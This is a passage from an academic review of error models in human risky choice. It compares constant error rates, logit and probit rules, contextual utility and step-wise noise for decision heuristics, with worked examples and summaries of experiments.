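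The comparison may have slightly understated how well constant error fits the data. The number of wrong predictions changes in jumps as the core model's parameters change, so ordinary estimation software does not work, and Carbone and Hey used a search procedure that could miss the best fit. Even so, their results make it hard to accept Harless and Camerer's ranking of theories as final, since a different error mechanism might have produced a different ranking.

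Carbone and Hey also looked for a psychological reason why errors might be constant. In Steven Shugan's "cost of thinking" theory from 1980, a person keeps comparing two options until the chance of a mistake falls below a chosen level. Hard problems then take longer than easy ones but produce no more errors. Carbone and Hey object that the number of comparisons needed depends on the difference in value between the options, and anyone who knew this difference would already know which option was better. A person could avoid this circularity by stopping once the comparisons favoured one option by a fixed margin, but they would then make fewer errors when the options were far apart in value, so the error rate would not be constant.

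A constant error rate is least believable when some problems are much easier than others. If ε is 0.20, then one time in five a person should choose a gamble that is worse in every respect. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, judge an error rate that ignores the features of the problem to be inadequate in most circumstances, citing a 1998 study by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. Carbone and Hey likewise say that numerous experiments have found more errors on some kinds of question than on others. Brandstätter and colleagues found that choices are more lopsided when the priority heuristic stops early, which also suggests that the error rate varies. A separate error rate for each step at which the heuristic can stop could accommodate this pattern.

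### Trembles alongside other kinds of error

When a model's only error term is a constant error rate, that rate has to account for everything the core model gets wrong. In Hilbig's 2008 experiment, the estimated error rate for the priority heuristic would be 0.37. Hilbig's results suggest that the core model is wrong, although the rate, taken literally, would mean that people use the heuristic carelessly.

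A change of strategy can also look like error. Someone who uses take-the-best on most problems and weighted adding on the rest may make no mistakes and still have a sizeable ε under either strategy. In *Strategy Inference and Switch Detection Method Generalizes to Category Learning*, Hough, Gluck and Lee describe newer Bayesian models that don't assume a single fixed strategy and are meant to detect such switches.

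The constant error has a narrower meaning when a model includes another source of variation. Suppose a strength-dependent model gives a person probability q of choosing a particular option. With a tremble added, the probability becomes

(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)

If the model gives an option a probability q of 0.0001 and the person chooses it through a lapse of attention, this one choice multiplies the likelihood by 0.0001. The fitted model may need much more noise in every other problem to make the choice less improbable. A tremble of 0.01 raises the choice's probability to just over 0.01, so the lapse has far less influence on the other estimates.

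Random preference models need a constant error rate even more. If every preference a person might draw favours the same gamble, the model gives the other gamble a zero probability of being chosen. Choosing it once by mistake then reduces the likelihood of the person's whole set of choices to zero.

Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Sugden compared such combinations in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (2002), using two samples of 46 people who each faced 90 problems. The best-fitting model combined rank-dependent utility with random preferences and a tremble. As subjects gained experience, trembles became rarer and choices moved closer to expected utility theory.

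This decline suggests that the tremble partly measures inattention or unfamiliarity with the task, both of which practice should reduce. If the tremble reflected only a permanent flaw in the core model, there would be no obvious reason for it to shrink. The evidence is not conclusive, because some of the decline could have come from subjects changing strategy during the experiment. It is also impossible to tell slips from inattention using the choices alone, because a person who picks the wrong gamble by accident 2 percent of the time has the same error rate as one who stops paying attention and guesses 4 percent of the time.

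## The case for errors that shrink as preferences strengthen

The most common alternative to a constant error rate is one that falls as preferences strengthen, so that most mistakes occur when the options are nearly tied. The evidence for this general idea is good, but the usual formulas have some odd consequences, and anyone using them with a heuristic must first decide how to measure strength of preference.

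### Noise in the comparison

The pattern was already visible in Mosteller and Nogee's experiment. *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (Stott, 2006) reproduces the results for one subject, who repeatedly saw a gamble with about a one-in-three chance of winning. The subject always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, the share of acceptances rose gradually. With a constant error rate, the share would have jumped at the prize where the subject's preference changed and stayed flat on either side.

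The usual explanation goes back to Thurstone and, before him, to Gustav Fechner, who wrote about measuring sensation in 1860. Someone who compares two weights by hand senses the difference with some noise. This noise can make the heavier weight seem lighter when the difference is small, but not when it is large. Economists often apply the same idea to choices between gambles, in a form associated with a 1994 study by John Hey and Chris Orme.

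A core model assigns values V(A) and V(B) to two gambles. The person perceives the difference V(B) − V(A) plus a random error that averages zero, and chooses B if the total is positive. If B is worth 5 more than A, the person chooses wrongly only when the error is below −5. If B is worth 50 more, the error has to be below −50, which is much less likely.

The exact probabilities depend on the distribution of the noise. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ gives the probit rule:

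P(choose B) = Φ((V(B) − V(A)) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Noise with a logistic distribution, which has a similar bell shape but produces extreme values more often, gives the logit rule:

P(choose B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(V(B) − V(A))))

The consistency parameter λ sets how strongly a person's choices depend on the difference in value between the options. At λ = 0 the person chooses at random, and as λ grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the better option.

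| Difference in value | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

Probit and logit rules are hard to tell apart in practice. A probit rule with σ = 8 gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.89 and 0.99 for differences of 5, 10 and 20, almost the same as those from a logit rule with λ = 0.2.

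A value of λ means little without the units. If an experimenter records the same amounts in pence instead of pounds, every difference becomes 100 times larger, and λ must become 100 times smaller to give the same probabilities.

### Giving a heuristic a strength of preference

These rules need valuations, so Spiliopoulos and Hertwig propose treating the last values a heuristic compares as if they were valuations. For example, maximin ends by comparing the two gambles' minimum outcomes, so each gamble's value is its minimum outcome.

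In the standard example, gamble A has a minimum of 10 and gamble B a minimum of 15. With λ = 0.2, the difference of 5 gives B a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × 5)) = 0.73

If shown the pair twice, this person would give different answers about 39 percent of the time. If B's minimum were 30 instead of 15, the difference would be 20, and the person would switch less than 4 percent of the time.

The core of the heuristic stays simple, since the person still only compares two minimums and never multiplies an amount by a probability. The published, error-free heuristic is the limiting case in which λ is very large, so a researcher can estimate λ to find out how closely a person follows it. The same method works for maximax, which compares maximum gains, and for the equiprobable heuristic, which compares the sums of the outcomes.

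The logit rule works less well for the priority heuristic, which can stop at different steps. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig would apply the rule at the deciding step. For A and B, that is step 2, where the probabilities of the minimum gains differ by 0.15. With λ = 0.2, this difference gives B a probability of only 0.51 of being chosen. Raising this to 0.73 would require a λ of about 6.7, but then a difference of 10 in the minimum gains at step 1 would make errors practically impossible. They accept that steps comparing such different quantities may each need their own error parameter.

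The last comparison is also a doubtful measure of how strongly people favour an option. Under maximin, a difference of 5 between the minimums implies the same strength of preference whether the gambles' other features support the choice or oppose it. Hilbig's participants followed the priority heuristic far more often when other considerations supported its choice. This is partly because the heuristic was the wrong core model for many of them, but it also suggests that a single comparison is a poor guide to consistency. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig themselves say that nobody has yet tested how well heuristics in general predict strength of preference, and that poor results might lead researchers to develop new heuristics.

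### Evidence from consistency and model fit

Subjects who answer the same questions twice switch answers more often on some questions than on others, whereas a constant error rate would make switching equally likely on all of them. Stott lists eight experiments of this kind, with average switching rates between 12 and 33 percent. In one of them, 40 subjects answered 42 questions twice, and the rate ranged from zero on some questions to 40 percent on others. If every question had the average rate of 12 percent, a rate of 40 percent would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

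Response times also appear to vary with strength of preference. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig cite several studies in which people took longer to choose between options of similar value. Models in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches the threshold for one option explain both these slower choices and the higher error rate between close options. The closer the options are in value, the more slowly the evidence builds up and the more likely noise is to carry it to the wrong threshold.

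Testing directly whether stronger preferences produce more consistent choices is hard, because researchers usually measure how strongly someone prefers a gamble by fitting a model to that person's choices. If the model contains a logit rule, it already assumes this relationship. A fair test has to measure strength in one set of choices and check consistency in another, or avoid assuming a particular formula. As evidence that does not depend on the formula, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig cite two papers by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Michele Garagnani, from 2021 and 2022, who report that consistency rises strongly with strength of preference, both in choices between gambles and in choices between earlier and later payments.

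Stott's own experiment compared how well the choice rules fit the data. It started from cumulative prospect theory and combined eight formulas for the value of money, eight for the weighting of probabilities and four choice rules, giving 256 versions of the theory. At the University of Warwick, 96 people each chose one gamble from each of 90 pairs, with prizes of up to £40,000. Afterwards, Stott played out one of each person's chosen gambles, scaled down so that the largest prize was £5.

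Stott fitted all 256 versions to each person's choices and ranked them from best to worst, with a penalty for extra parameters. A choice rule that made no difference would have an average rank of 128.5.

| Choice rule | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Luce (uses the ratio of the two values) | 107.4 |
| Logit | 116.9 |
| Probit | 119.8 |
| Constant error | 169.1 |

The best complete version used a logit rule, and none of the ten best used constant error. Constant error performed much worse than the other three rules, which differed little from one another. The ranking of those three depends on the formulas used for value and probability.

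The Luce rule's first-place ranking deserves particular caution. The rule is equivalent to a logit rule applied to the difference in log values. When Wilcox fitted a rule of this kind to Hey and Orme's data, it did worse than all three alternatives, including the ordinary logit rule.

Stott's results also conflict with those of Carbone and Hey, who found that some core models worked better with a constant error rate. Stott suggests that their questions may have been too similar in difficulty to reveal the weakness of a constant rate. In Stott's experiment, some pairs split the participants almost evenly, while on others 99 percent agreed. A constant error rate cannot easily explain such a range, although differences in people's preferences account for some of it.

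There is less evidence about heuristics. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig mention a 2021 study by Christin Schulze, Hertwig and Thorsten Pachur, which found that logit and probit rules clearly outperformed constant error in the social-circle heuristic. This heuristic describes how people judge which of two things is more common by thinking of people they know, so the result may not carry over to gambles.

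### Telling core models apart

A strength-dependent rule can also distinguish core models that always favour the same option as each other. Suppose a person repeatedly faces two choices. The first is between 30 for certain and an even chance of 50 or nothing. The second is between 30 for certain and a gamble that pays 24 with probability 0.95 and 44 with probability 0.05. Both gambles have an expected value of 25 and a worst outcome below 30, so expected value and maximin both favour the certain 30 each time.

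| | Difference in expected value | Difference in minimum | Expected value, λ = 0.2 | Maximin, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 5 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.998 |
| Second choice | 5 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

With a constant error rate, the two core models make identical predictions, so repeating the choices could not separate them. With a logit rule, expected value predicts equal consistency in the two choices for any λ, while maximin predicts greater consistency in the first. According to Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, Zilker (2022) compared several choice rules and concluded that strength-dependent rules make model comparisons more informative than constant error does.

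This extra information is useful only if the choice rule is roughly right. Someone who used maximin and made errors at a constant rate of 20 percent would choose the certain 30 equally often in both choices. A researcher who assumed a logit rule would take this as evidence that the person used expected value.

### More risk aversion, more risk-taking

The logit rule has a stranger problem when economists use it to measure attitudes to risk. They often assume that the utility of an amount x is

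u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

or ln x when ρ = 1. The coefficient ρ measures risk aversion. At ρ = 0, a person cares only about the average payoff, and a higher ρ makes each additional pound add less utility.

Consider a choice, which Wilcox also uses, between 100 for certain and an even chance of 50 or 150. The average payoffs are equal, so anyone with a positive ρ should prefer the certain 100. One would expect people with a higher ρ to choose it more often. With expected utility and a logit rule, and with λ fixed at 2, the probabilities are as follows:

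| ρ | Utility difference in favour of the certain 100 | Chance of choosing the certain 100 | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Up to a point, raising ρ makes the person more likely to choose the certain 100. After that, the more risk averse the person is, the more often the model predicts that they will gamble. At ρ = 2 the person seems to be guessing, although the certain amount should be more attractive to them than at any lower ρ.

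The reversal happens because a higher ρ shrinks all the utilities. Between 50 and 150, utility rises by 100 when ρ = 0 but by only about 0.013 when ρ = 2. The certain 100's advantage grows as a share of that rise but becomes tiny in absolute terms, and the logit rule depends only on the absolute difference. A person with ρ = 1 therefore makes the same choices in this problem as someone with ρ of about 0.01, who hardly cares about risk.

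Expected utility theory allows the utilities to be rescaled by any positive factor. Wilcox tried five scalings, and none removed the problem in every case. Two worked for a pair of gambles built from 0, 50 and 100, but all five failed for a pair built from 50, 100 and 150.

Letting λ differ between people does not solve the reversal problem either. Wilcox estimated ρ and λ for each of 53 people who had made 500 choices in Hey's 2001 experiment. People with a higher ρ also had a higher λ, by just enough to cancel the reversal for the amounts in that experiment. The same relationship between ρ and λ would not cancel it for prizes of 100, 150 and 200.

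### Dividing by the range of utilities

Wilcox's remedy, called contextual utility, measures the difference in value relative to the range of utilities in the pair. For a safer gamble S and a riskier gamble T, the logit version is

P(choose S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λD)), where D = (V(S) − V(T)) / (u(max) − u(min))

Here max and min are the largest and smallest amounts that either gamble can pay. In the choice between the certain 100 and the gamble, they are 150 and 50. With λ set to 10, which is not comparable with the earlier value of 2 because the differences are now fractions, the results become:

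| ρ | Utility difference | Utility range | D | Chance of choosing the certain 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 32.08 | 0.033 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 10.35 | 0.066 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 0.131 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.92 |

The probability of choosing the certain amount now rises steadily with ρ. Wilcox proves that the same pattern holds among people who follow expected utility theory and have the same λ. It applies to every choice between a safer gamble and a more spread-out one with the same average, as long as both gambles draw on the same three amounts.

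Some psychological evidence supports dividing by the range. In experiments from the 1950s, listeners confused the same tones more often when they heard them among a wider range of tones. Wilcox assumes that a wider range of utilities likewise makes a given difference harder to perceive. Under this assumption, raising the stakes may not reduce errors. With the utility function above, multiplying every amount in a pair by ten leaves the contextual-utility probabilities unchanged, whereas under an ordinary logit rule with ρ = 0.25, the same change makes the utility differences more than five times larger.

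Wilcox tested the idea on Hey and Orme's data, in which 80 people chose between gambles built from 0, 10, 20 and 30 pounds. Wilcox estimated each model from choices involving either 0, 10 and 20 pounds or 0, 10 and 30 pounds, then predicted the same people's choices between gambles built from 10, 20 and 30 pounds. This was a demanding test, because people took the safer gamble 76 percent of the time in the choices used for estimation and only 38 percent of the time in the choices being predicted.

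Contextual utility predicted the new choices significantly better than the ordinary logit rule, the logarithmic version and a random preference model. Switching from the ordinary logit rule to contextual utility improved the log-likelihood of the predictions by up to 113, whereas changing the core model from expected utility to rank-dependent utility improved it by at most 21. When Wilcox compared the models' fit to the choices used to estimate them, the core model mattered more, and contextual utility's lead over the ordinary logit rule was not clearly significant.

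A later experiment suggests that the range of utilities is only part of the explanation. Butler and colleagues examined the assumption that each gamble has its own amount of noise, regardless of the alternative. They gave 138 students repeated choices involving either a long shot with a 25 percent chance of £40 or a safer bet with a 65 or 90 percent chance of £10. They paired each bet with a series of increasingly attractive alternatives. The noisier a bet is, the more gradually people should abandon it as the alternative improves.

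When the alternatives were certain amounts between £4 and £10, the long shot appeared noisier than the £10 bet. When the alternatives were chances of winning £60, the £10 bet appeared noisier. The noise therefore depends on the pair, which contradicts the standard model. Contextual utility predicts more noise when the payoffs in a pair span a wider range, so it can explain only the first result. Against a certain amount, the range is £0 to £40 for the long shot and £0 to £10 for the £10 bet, so the long shot should be noisier. Against a chance of £60, the range is £0 to £60 for both bets, so they should be equally noisy. Butler and colleagues found that a different variant by Pavlo Blavatskyy could produce both results, as could a random preference model.

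### Choices of plainly worse gambles

Strength-dependent rules also predict too many obvious mistakes. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some amount. For example, a 0.50 chance of winning 100 dominates a 0.45 chance of winning 100. Their expected values are 50 and 45, so a logit rule with λ = 0.2 predicts that a person who maximises expected value will choose the worse gamble 27 percent of the time. The maximin user in the earlier example chooses A over B just as often, but here the worse gamble has no advantage over the better one.

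Butler and colleagues cite experiments in which people violated dominance far less often than the standard model predicts. Stott's comparison could not reveal this weakness because it left out dominated gambles. Dividing by the range of utilities does not fix the problem. In this example, it turns the difference of 5 into 0.05, and with λ = 10 the predicted share of mistakes rises to 38 percent.

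Wilcox deals with this by treating pairs with a dominated gamble separately. In those pairs, a person chooses wrongly only if their attention lapses, which happens with a fixed probability and makes the choice random. Defenders of the priority heuristic also exclude such pairs from its range. Maximin needs a similar exception because the minimum gain is zero in both gambles, so a logit rule gives each a probability of 0.50 whatever λ is.

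These exceptions are reasonable when anyone can see which gamble is better. They are harder to defend for gambles with many outcomes, because a person may have to compare them carefully to notice that one dominates. In effect, Wilcox's solution restores a constant error rate for the pairs in which one option is most clearly better, where a strength-dependent rule ought to work best.

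## The case for a separate error at each aspect

The priority heuristic compares amounts of money at some steps and probabilities at others, and a person who reads amounts carefully may be careless with probabilities. A model with aspect-specific errors therefore lets the size of the error differ between aspects, or between steps of the heuristic. A rater might likewise find it easy to tell which of two answers is shorter and hard to tell which is more accurate.

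Spiliopoulos and Hertwig distinguish valuation errors, which occur in the final comparison that produces the choice, from procedural errors, which occur in any earlier operation, such as finding a gamble's minimum or judging whether two minimums differ by enough to stop. Since people can make mistakes in any of these operations, a fully realistic model would have an error in each.

The heuristic's thresholds provide a common scale for money and probability, which weakens the argument that separate errors are needed because no such scale exists. For gambles A and B, the threshold is 10 for gains and 0.10 for probabilities. Measured in thresholds, the gap of 5 between the minimum gains becomes 0.5, and the gap of 0.15 between their probabilities becomes 1.5. A researcher could then add noise of the same size to both. But this works only if people's imprecision about each aspect is proportional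 to its threshold, and Brandstätter and colleagues offered the thresholds only as a crude estimate.

Researchers can model aspect-specific error by estimating a fixed error rate for each deciding step, adding noise to every difference the person perceives, or letting the error rate rise with the number of steps.

### A fixed rate for each deciding step

The simplest version groups problems by deciding step and estimates a constant error rate for each group. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig call an error rate "conditionally fixed" when it depends on some feature of the task. In their example, a person errs more often when choosing among four options than between two.

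The person in the earlier example contradicted the heuristic in 10 of 50 choices. Suppose that 25 of the problems stop at step 1 and 25 stop at step 2, and that two of the errors came at step 1 and eight at step 2.

| | One error rate | Two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error at step 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Estimated error at step 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Log-likelihood | −25.02 | −22.64 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 53.95 | 53.11 |

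The usual test of whether the second rate is necessary doubles the gain in log-likelihood, which gives 4.76. If the true rates were equal, a value this high would occur only about 3 percent of the time, so the test favours two rates. The BIC favours them only slightly, with an improvement of 0.84 that corresponds to odds of roughly 1.5 to 1. If one of the eight errors at step 2 had happened at step 1 instead, the BIC for two rates would have been 55.82, and the BIC would have favoured a single rate.

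With 100 problems and the same proportions of errors, the BIC would improve by 4.9 with separate error rates, which corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1 in their favour. But 100 problems is a long session, and the priority heuristic has a third step that would need its own rate. With 50 problems, a person whose true rates were 0.08 and 0.32 would show a significant difference only about 60 percent of the time.

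Even a clear difference between the rates would not prove that people handle one aspect less accurately than the other. The problems that stop at step 1 might have larger gaps, and an ordinary strength-dependent error could then produce the same difference. An experimenter would need to vary the size of the gaps at each step to tell these explanations apart.

### Noise in every comparison

Rieskamp (2008), in *The probabilistic nature of preferential choice*, tested a probabilistic version of a simple choice heuristic. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig describe it as a stochastic priority heuristic in which the difference a person perceives at each step varies randomly around the true one. The person compares the perceived difference with the threshold for that step and either stops or moves on.

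With normally distributed noise, the chances of stopping are easy to calculate. Let d be the true difference in B's favour, t the threshold and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Then

P(stop and choose B) = Φ((d − t) / σ)

P(stop and choose A) = Φ((−d − t) / σ)

and otherwise the person goes on to the next step. Suppose σ is 5 for gains and 0.05 for probabilities. B's minimum gain is 5 higher than A's and the threshold is 10, so the person stops at step 1 and chooses B with probability Φ(−1), or 0.16. At step 2, the difference of 0.15 is well above the threshold of 0.10, and a person who gets that far chooses B with probability Φ(1), or 0.84. A person who misses the difference at step 2 compares the maximum gains, where A's lead of 40 is too large to overlook.

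| What the person does | Probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates B's lead in minimum gain and stops at step 1 | 0.159 | B |
| Thinks A has a much higher minimum and stops at step 1 | 0.001 | A |
| Passes step 1 and stops at step 2 | 0.707 | B |
| Passes both steps and compares maximum gains | 0.133 | A |

Altogether, the person chooses B about 87 percent of the time. Nearly all the choices of A occur because the person underestimates the gap in probability and goes on to compare the maximum gains, not because they misjudge which gamble is better on the aspect that should have decided the choice. Errors can also lead to the predicted choice. Nearly a fifth of the choices of B come from stopping at step 1, where the heuristic should have continued.

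Choices from this pair are more informative about the noise in probabilities than about the noise in gains. Doubling the noise in probabilities to 0.10 lowers B's share to 74 percent, while doubling the noise in gains to 10 lowers it only to 83 percent. To estimate both, an experimenter needs some pairs whose minimum gains differ by close to the threshold for gains and others whose probabilities differ by close to the threshold for probabilities. The noise may also be in the thresholds rather than in perception, since a person who perceived every difference exactly but whose thresholds varied between occasions would make almost the same choices.

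The model partly explains why some problems produce larger majorities. One example is the choice between a certain 3,000 and a 0.80 chance of 4,000, compared with its scaled-down version. If the noise in gains is again a twentieth of the maximum gain, here 200, and the noise in probabilities is 0.05, the person should almost never turn down the certain 3,000 but should depart from the heuristic's prediction 16 percent of the time in the scaled-down problem. Most of these departures happen because the person sees a gap of 0.05 in probability as 0.10 or more and stops too early. In the 1979 data, 20 percent of people went against the heuristic in the first problem and 35 percent in the second. The model correctly predicts the direction of the change but predicts too few departures in both problems. Some people in the data may not have been using the heuristic.

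### When errors outnumber correct choices

Noise at each step can also make a person choose against the heuristic more than half the time, which most choice rules do not allow.

In Hilbig's pair with maximum gains of 4,000 and 3,150, the heuristic picks the second gamble because its minimum gain is less likely, by exactly the 0.10 needed to stop. Half of the people who reach that step will therefore perceive too small a gap and go on to compare the maximum gains, which favour the first gamble. Others will choose the first gamble at step 1 because they overestimate its lead in minimum gain. With noise of 200 in gains and 0.05 in probabilities, only 45 percent choose the gamble that the heuristic predicts.

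Hilbig's participants followed the heuristic 19 percent of the time in pairs of this kind, and adding noise does not lower the predicted share that far. Doubling both noise levels lowers it to 39 percent, but doubling them again raises it to 42 percent because choices become more random. Step-level errors could therefore explain some of the disagreement Hilbig found, but the heuristic would still have to be wrong for many participants.

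A model with a separate error at each aspect is harder to refute than one with a constant error. Under a constant error, if a person's choices in a single problem go clearly against the heuristic most of the time, that is strong evidence that the person is not using it. With separate errors, a researcher first has to work out which choices the errors could produce in that problem, which depends on the gaps and thresholds at every aspect.

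### Rieskamp's test

Rieskamp used data from three experimental studies to compare the probabilistic heuristic with a probabilistic version of cumulative prospect theory and with decision field theory. The probabilistic models predicted people's choices better than their deterministic counterparts did, and decision field theory gave the best account overall.

Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend's decision field theory (1993) describes a person whose attention moves back and forth while a preference builds up, and who chooses when the preference for one option becomes strong enough. The randomness is in this build-up, so the theory needs no separate choice rule. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and González-Vallejo (2009) count it among the very few models that can explain why people sometimes choose dominated gambles and why their choice probabilities don't always fit a consistent ranking.

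Rieskamp's results support adding some kind of error to the priority heuristic, but they are weaker evidence about which kind. A heuristic that allows no errors is easy to outperform with one that does. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also note that Rieskamp estimated the thresholds from data and let the order of the steps vary. These changes alter the core model, so some of the improvement over the published heuristic may not have come from the noise. Decision field theory's success is equally hard to interpret, because the theory differs from the heuristic both in how people use the aspects and in where the randomness comes from.

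### Steps that share a scale

Separate error sizes may be unnecessary if every step compares the same kind of quantity. Schulze, Pachur and Hertwig (2017) tested such a case in *How Does Instance-Based Inference About Event Frequencies Develop?* They asked 40 children and 40 adults which of two first names was more common in Germany. The 22 names made 231 pairs. Afterwards, the participants listed everyone they knew with each name.

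Under the social-circle model, a person who wants to know whether Michael or Thomas is more common considers themselves, their family, their friends and their acquaintances one at a time, not necessarily in that order. At each circle, they calculate the difference between the numbers of Michaels and Thomases as a proportion. If this difference reaches a threshold, they stop and pick the name that is ahead. Otherwise, they move on to another circle. The model adds normally distributed noise at every circle and uses the same formulas as the gamble example above, but with one σ throughout.

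The social-circle model best described 55 percent of the adults and 38 percent of the children. Most of the others fitted a strategy of counting everyone they knew with each name. Adults picked the more common name 64 percent of the time, against 57 percent for children. Because the estimated noise was similar in the two groups, Schulze and her colleagues concluded that the children's lower accuracy was not due to greater carelessness in carrying out their strategy. This is a useful example of what a noise estimate can show, but the evidence is modest. Only about 15 children fitted the model, and the overlapping ranges of uncertainty do not establish that the noise was equal in the two groups.

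Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2022), in *Does Social Sampling Differ Between Online and Offline Contacts?*, applied the model to 138 people in the UK, who judged which of two countries attracted more British visitors and then recalled people they knew who had been to each. One version of the model sorted acquaintances into the usual social circles, and another sorted them by whether contact was mostly online or face to face. Two-thirds of participants fitted one of these versions, 27 percent fitted the strategy of counting everyone, and the rest seemed to guess.

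Both experiments suggest that a step-by-step model with one noise parameter can describe many people well, but they don't show that the noise is equal at every step. A person might remember family members' names perfectly and acquaintances' names poorly, and the model would average over this difference.

In *Who you know is what you know* (Schulze, Hertwig and Pachur, 2021), strength-dependent error rules outperformed a constant error. This comparison also cannot show whether each social circle needs a separate error.

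### Errors that build up over steps

If a person can slip at each step, problems with more steps should produce more errors. If the chance of a slip is 5 percent at each step and any slip leads to the wrong choice, a person would err on 5 percent of one-step problems, about 10 percent of two-step problems and about 19 percent of four-step problems.

Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen (2017), in *From information processing to decisions*, tested this idea with take-the-best, a heuristic that checks one clue at a time. Their 104 participants each answered 40 problems of each of four types. Take-the-best needed one step for two of the types, two steps for another and four for the last. Their probabilistic version of the heuristic required errors to be more common in types that took more steps, without assuming any particular rate of increase.

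They also fitted take-the-best with a constant error. Minimum description length classified 7 percent of participants as using the constant-error version and 2 percent as using the version with increasing errors. With Bayes factors, the figures were 6 and 3 percent. In simulations, the method identified each strategy correctly more than 90 percent of the time, so it could probably have detected increasing errors if they had been common.

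Heck and colleagues regard the result as evidence against the idea that more steps in take-the-best lead to more errors. This evidence is weak, because only about nine people seem to have used take-the-best. If the two versions were equally common among its users, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18 percent of the time. The participants also had all the information in front of them, and people who had to recall each clue might make more errors as the number of clues grew.

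The experiment is more informative about the many participants who used weighted adding. For those whose errors varied with the strength of the evidence, the size of one option's overall advantage mattered, so a model with an error at each step of a heuristic would describe the wrong process.

Majorities shrank as the priority heuristic took more steps, which gives slightly more support to the idea that errors accumulate. But later steps also involve different aspects, and problems that reach those steps tend to have smaller gaps at the earlier aspects. The shrinking majorities could therefore come from any version of aspect-specific error, or from differences between people.

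### Comparing aspects and combining them

All these models assume that people compare options one aspect at a time. But people may instead form an overall value for each option and compare those values, in which case there would be no errors in comparing individual aspects. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, tested the models' assumption with a task in which each choice had a correct answer.

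Participants watched seven pairs of numbers appear one after another, with one number on the left and one on the right. Each pair stayed on the screen for 0.5 or 0.9 seconds. They then had to keep the side with the higher average or, in half of the trials, discard the side with the lower one. The experimenters used the same two sets of numbers in several arrangements. They paired numbers of similar size in one arrangement and shifted the pairing in the others so that the numbers in each pair differed more.

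The 106 participants whose data the researchers analysed were right 74 percent of the time when the paired numbers were close, but only 52 to 53 percent when they were further apart. Accuracy was almost the same at both speeds. The pairing would have made no difference if people had simply added up each side, so the result is strong evidence that they compared the numbers within each pair, even though they had no reason to do so in this task.

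One of the two explanations Mezzadri and Woodford considered is that larger differences are noisier. In their proportional error model, the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of σ|d|^α, where d is the difference between the two numbers. If α is 0, the standard deviation is the same for every pair, and if α is 1, it grows in proportion to the size of the difference.

A smaller example with three pairs shows the effect. Let the numbers on the left be 20, 50 and 80 and those on the right 22, 53 and 81, so the right side's total is 6 higher. With σ and α both equal to 1 and no memory loss, the predictions are:

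| Pairs (left, right) | Right minus left | Standard deviation of total noise | Chance of choosing the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 22), (50, 53), (80, 81) | 2, 3, 1 | 3.7 | 0.95 |
| (20, 53), (50, 81), (80, 22) | 33, 31, −58 | 73.6 | 0.53 |

The other explanation is that people distort the differences before adding them up, perhaps by giving large differences too much weight. If a person squared each difference but kept its sign, the second arrangement would give 1,089 + 961 − 3,364 = −1,314, and the person would tend to wrongly choose the left side. Because this mistake is systematic, repeating the problem would tend to produce the same wrong answer, whereas noise would produce a mixture of answers.

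Distortion alone gave the best fit for roughly 55 to 60 percent of participants, models with variable noise for 30 to 40 percent, and a model with neither for fewer than 10 percent. When Mezzadri and Woodford added models that combined distortion with variable noise, these fitted most participants best. An analysis that allowed only for noise would therefore have treated some systematic mistakes as random errors.

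When a heuristic relies on one comparison and the noise is proportional to the difference d, a person using it chooses correctly with probability Φ(d / (σd)), which equals Φ(1/σ) for any difference. The error rate is therefore constant, even though the error comes from misperceiving the difference. Larger differences would reduce errors only if the noise grew more slowly than the differences did, which the proportional error model allows when α is below 1.

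The experiment cannot show whether the noise affects each comparison separately or arises only when the person adds up the results. Mezzadri and Woodford point out that their models' predictions depend only on the total variance. The results support comparison by aspect, but participants had a reason to use all seven pairs. All the aspects were also numbers on one scale, so the results cannot show whether people judge money and probability with different precision.

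### Changes in the order of aspects

Some apparent noise may come from people looking at the aspects in a different order each time. *Stochastic Choice Heuristics* (Aschenbrenner, Albert and Schmalhofer, 1984) compared this explanation with the possibility that how attractive people find the options' features fluctuates. Eight students in Heidelberg chose between holiday destinations, magazine subscriptions, car rentals and universities. Each saw the same 144 pairs in about 20 sessions, far more repetition than most experiments on gambles provide.

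In the models, a person compares two options on one aspect after another and keeps a running total of the differences in attractiveness. The person chooses an option as soon as the total in its favour reaches a limit. To test fluctuating values, the experimenters put each session's ratings of the features into the model. To test a fluctuating order, they averaged the ratings and assumed people picked the next aspect at random, with important aspects more likely to come first.

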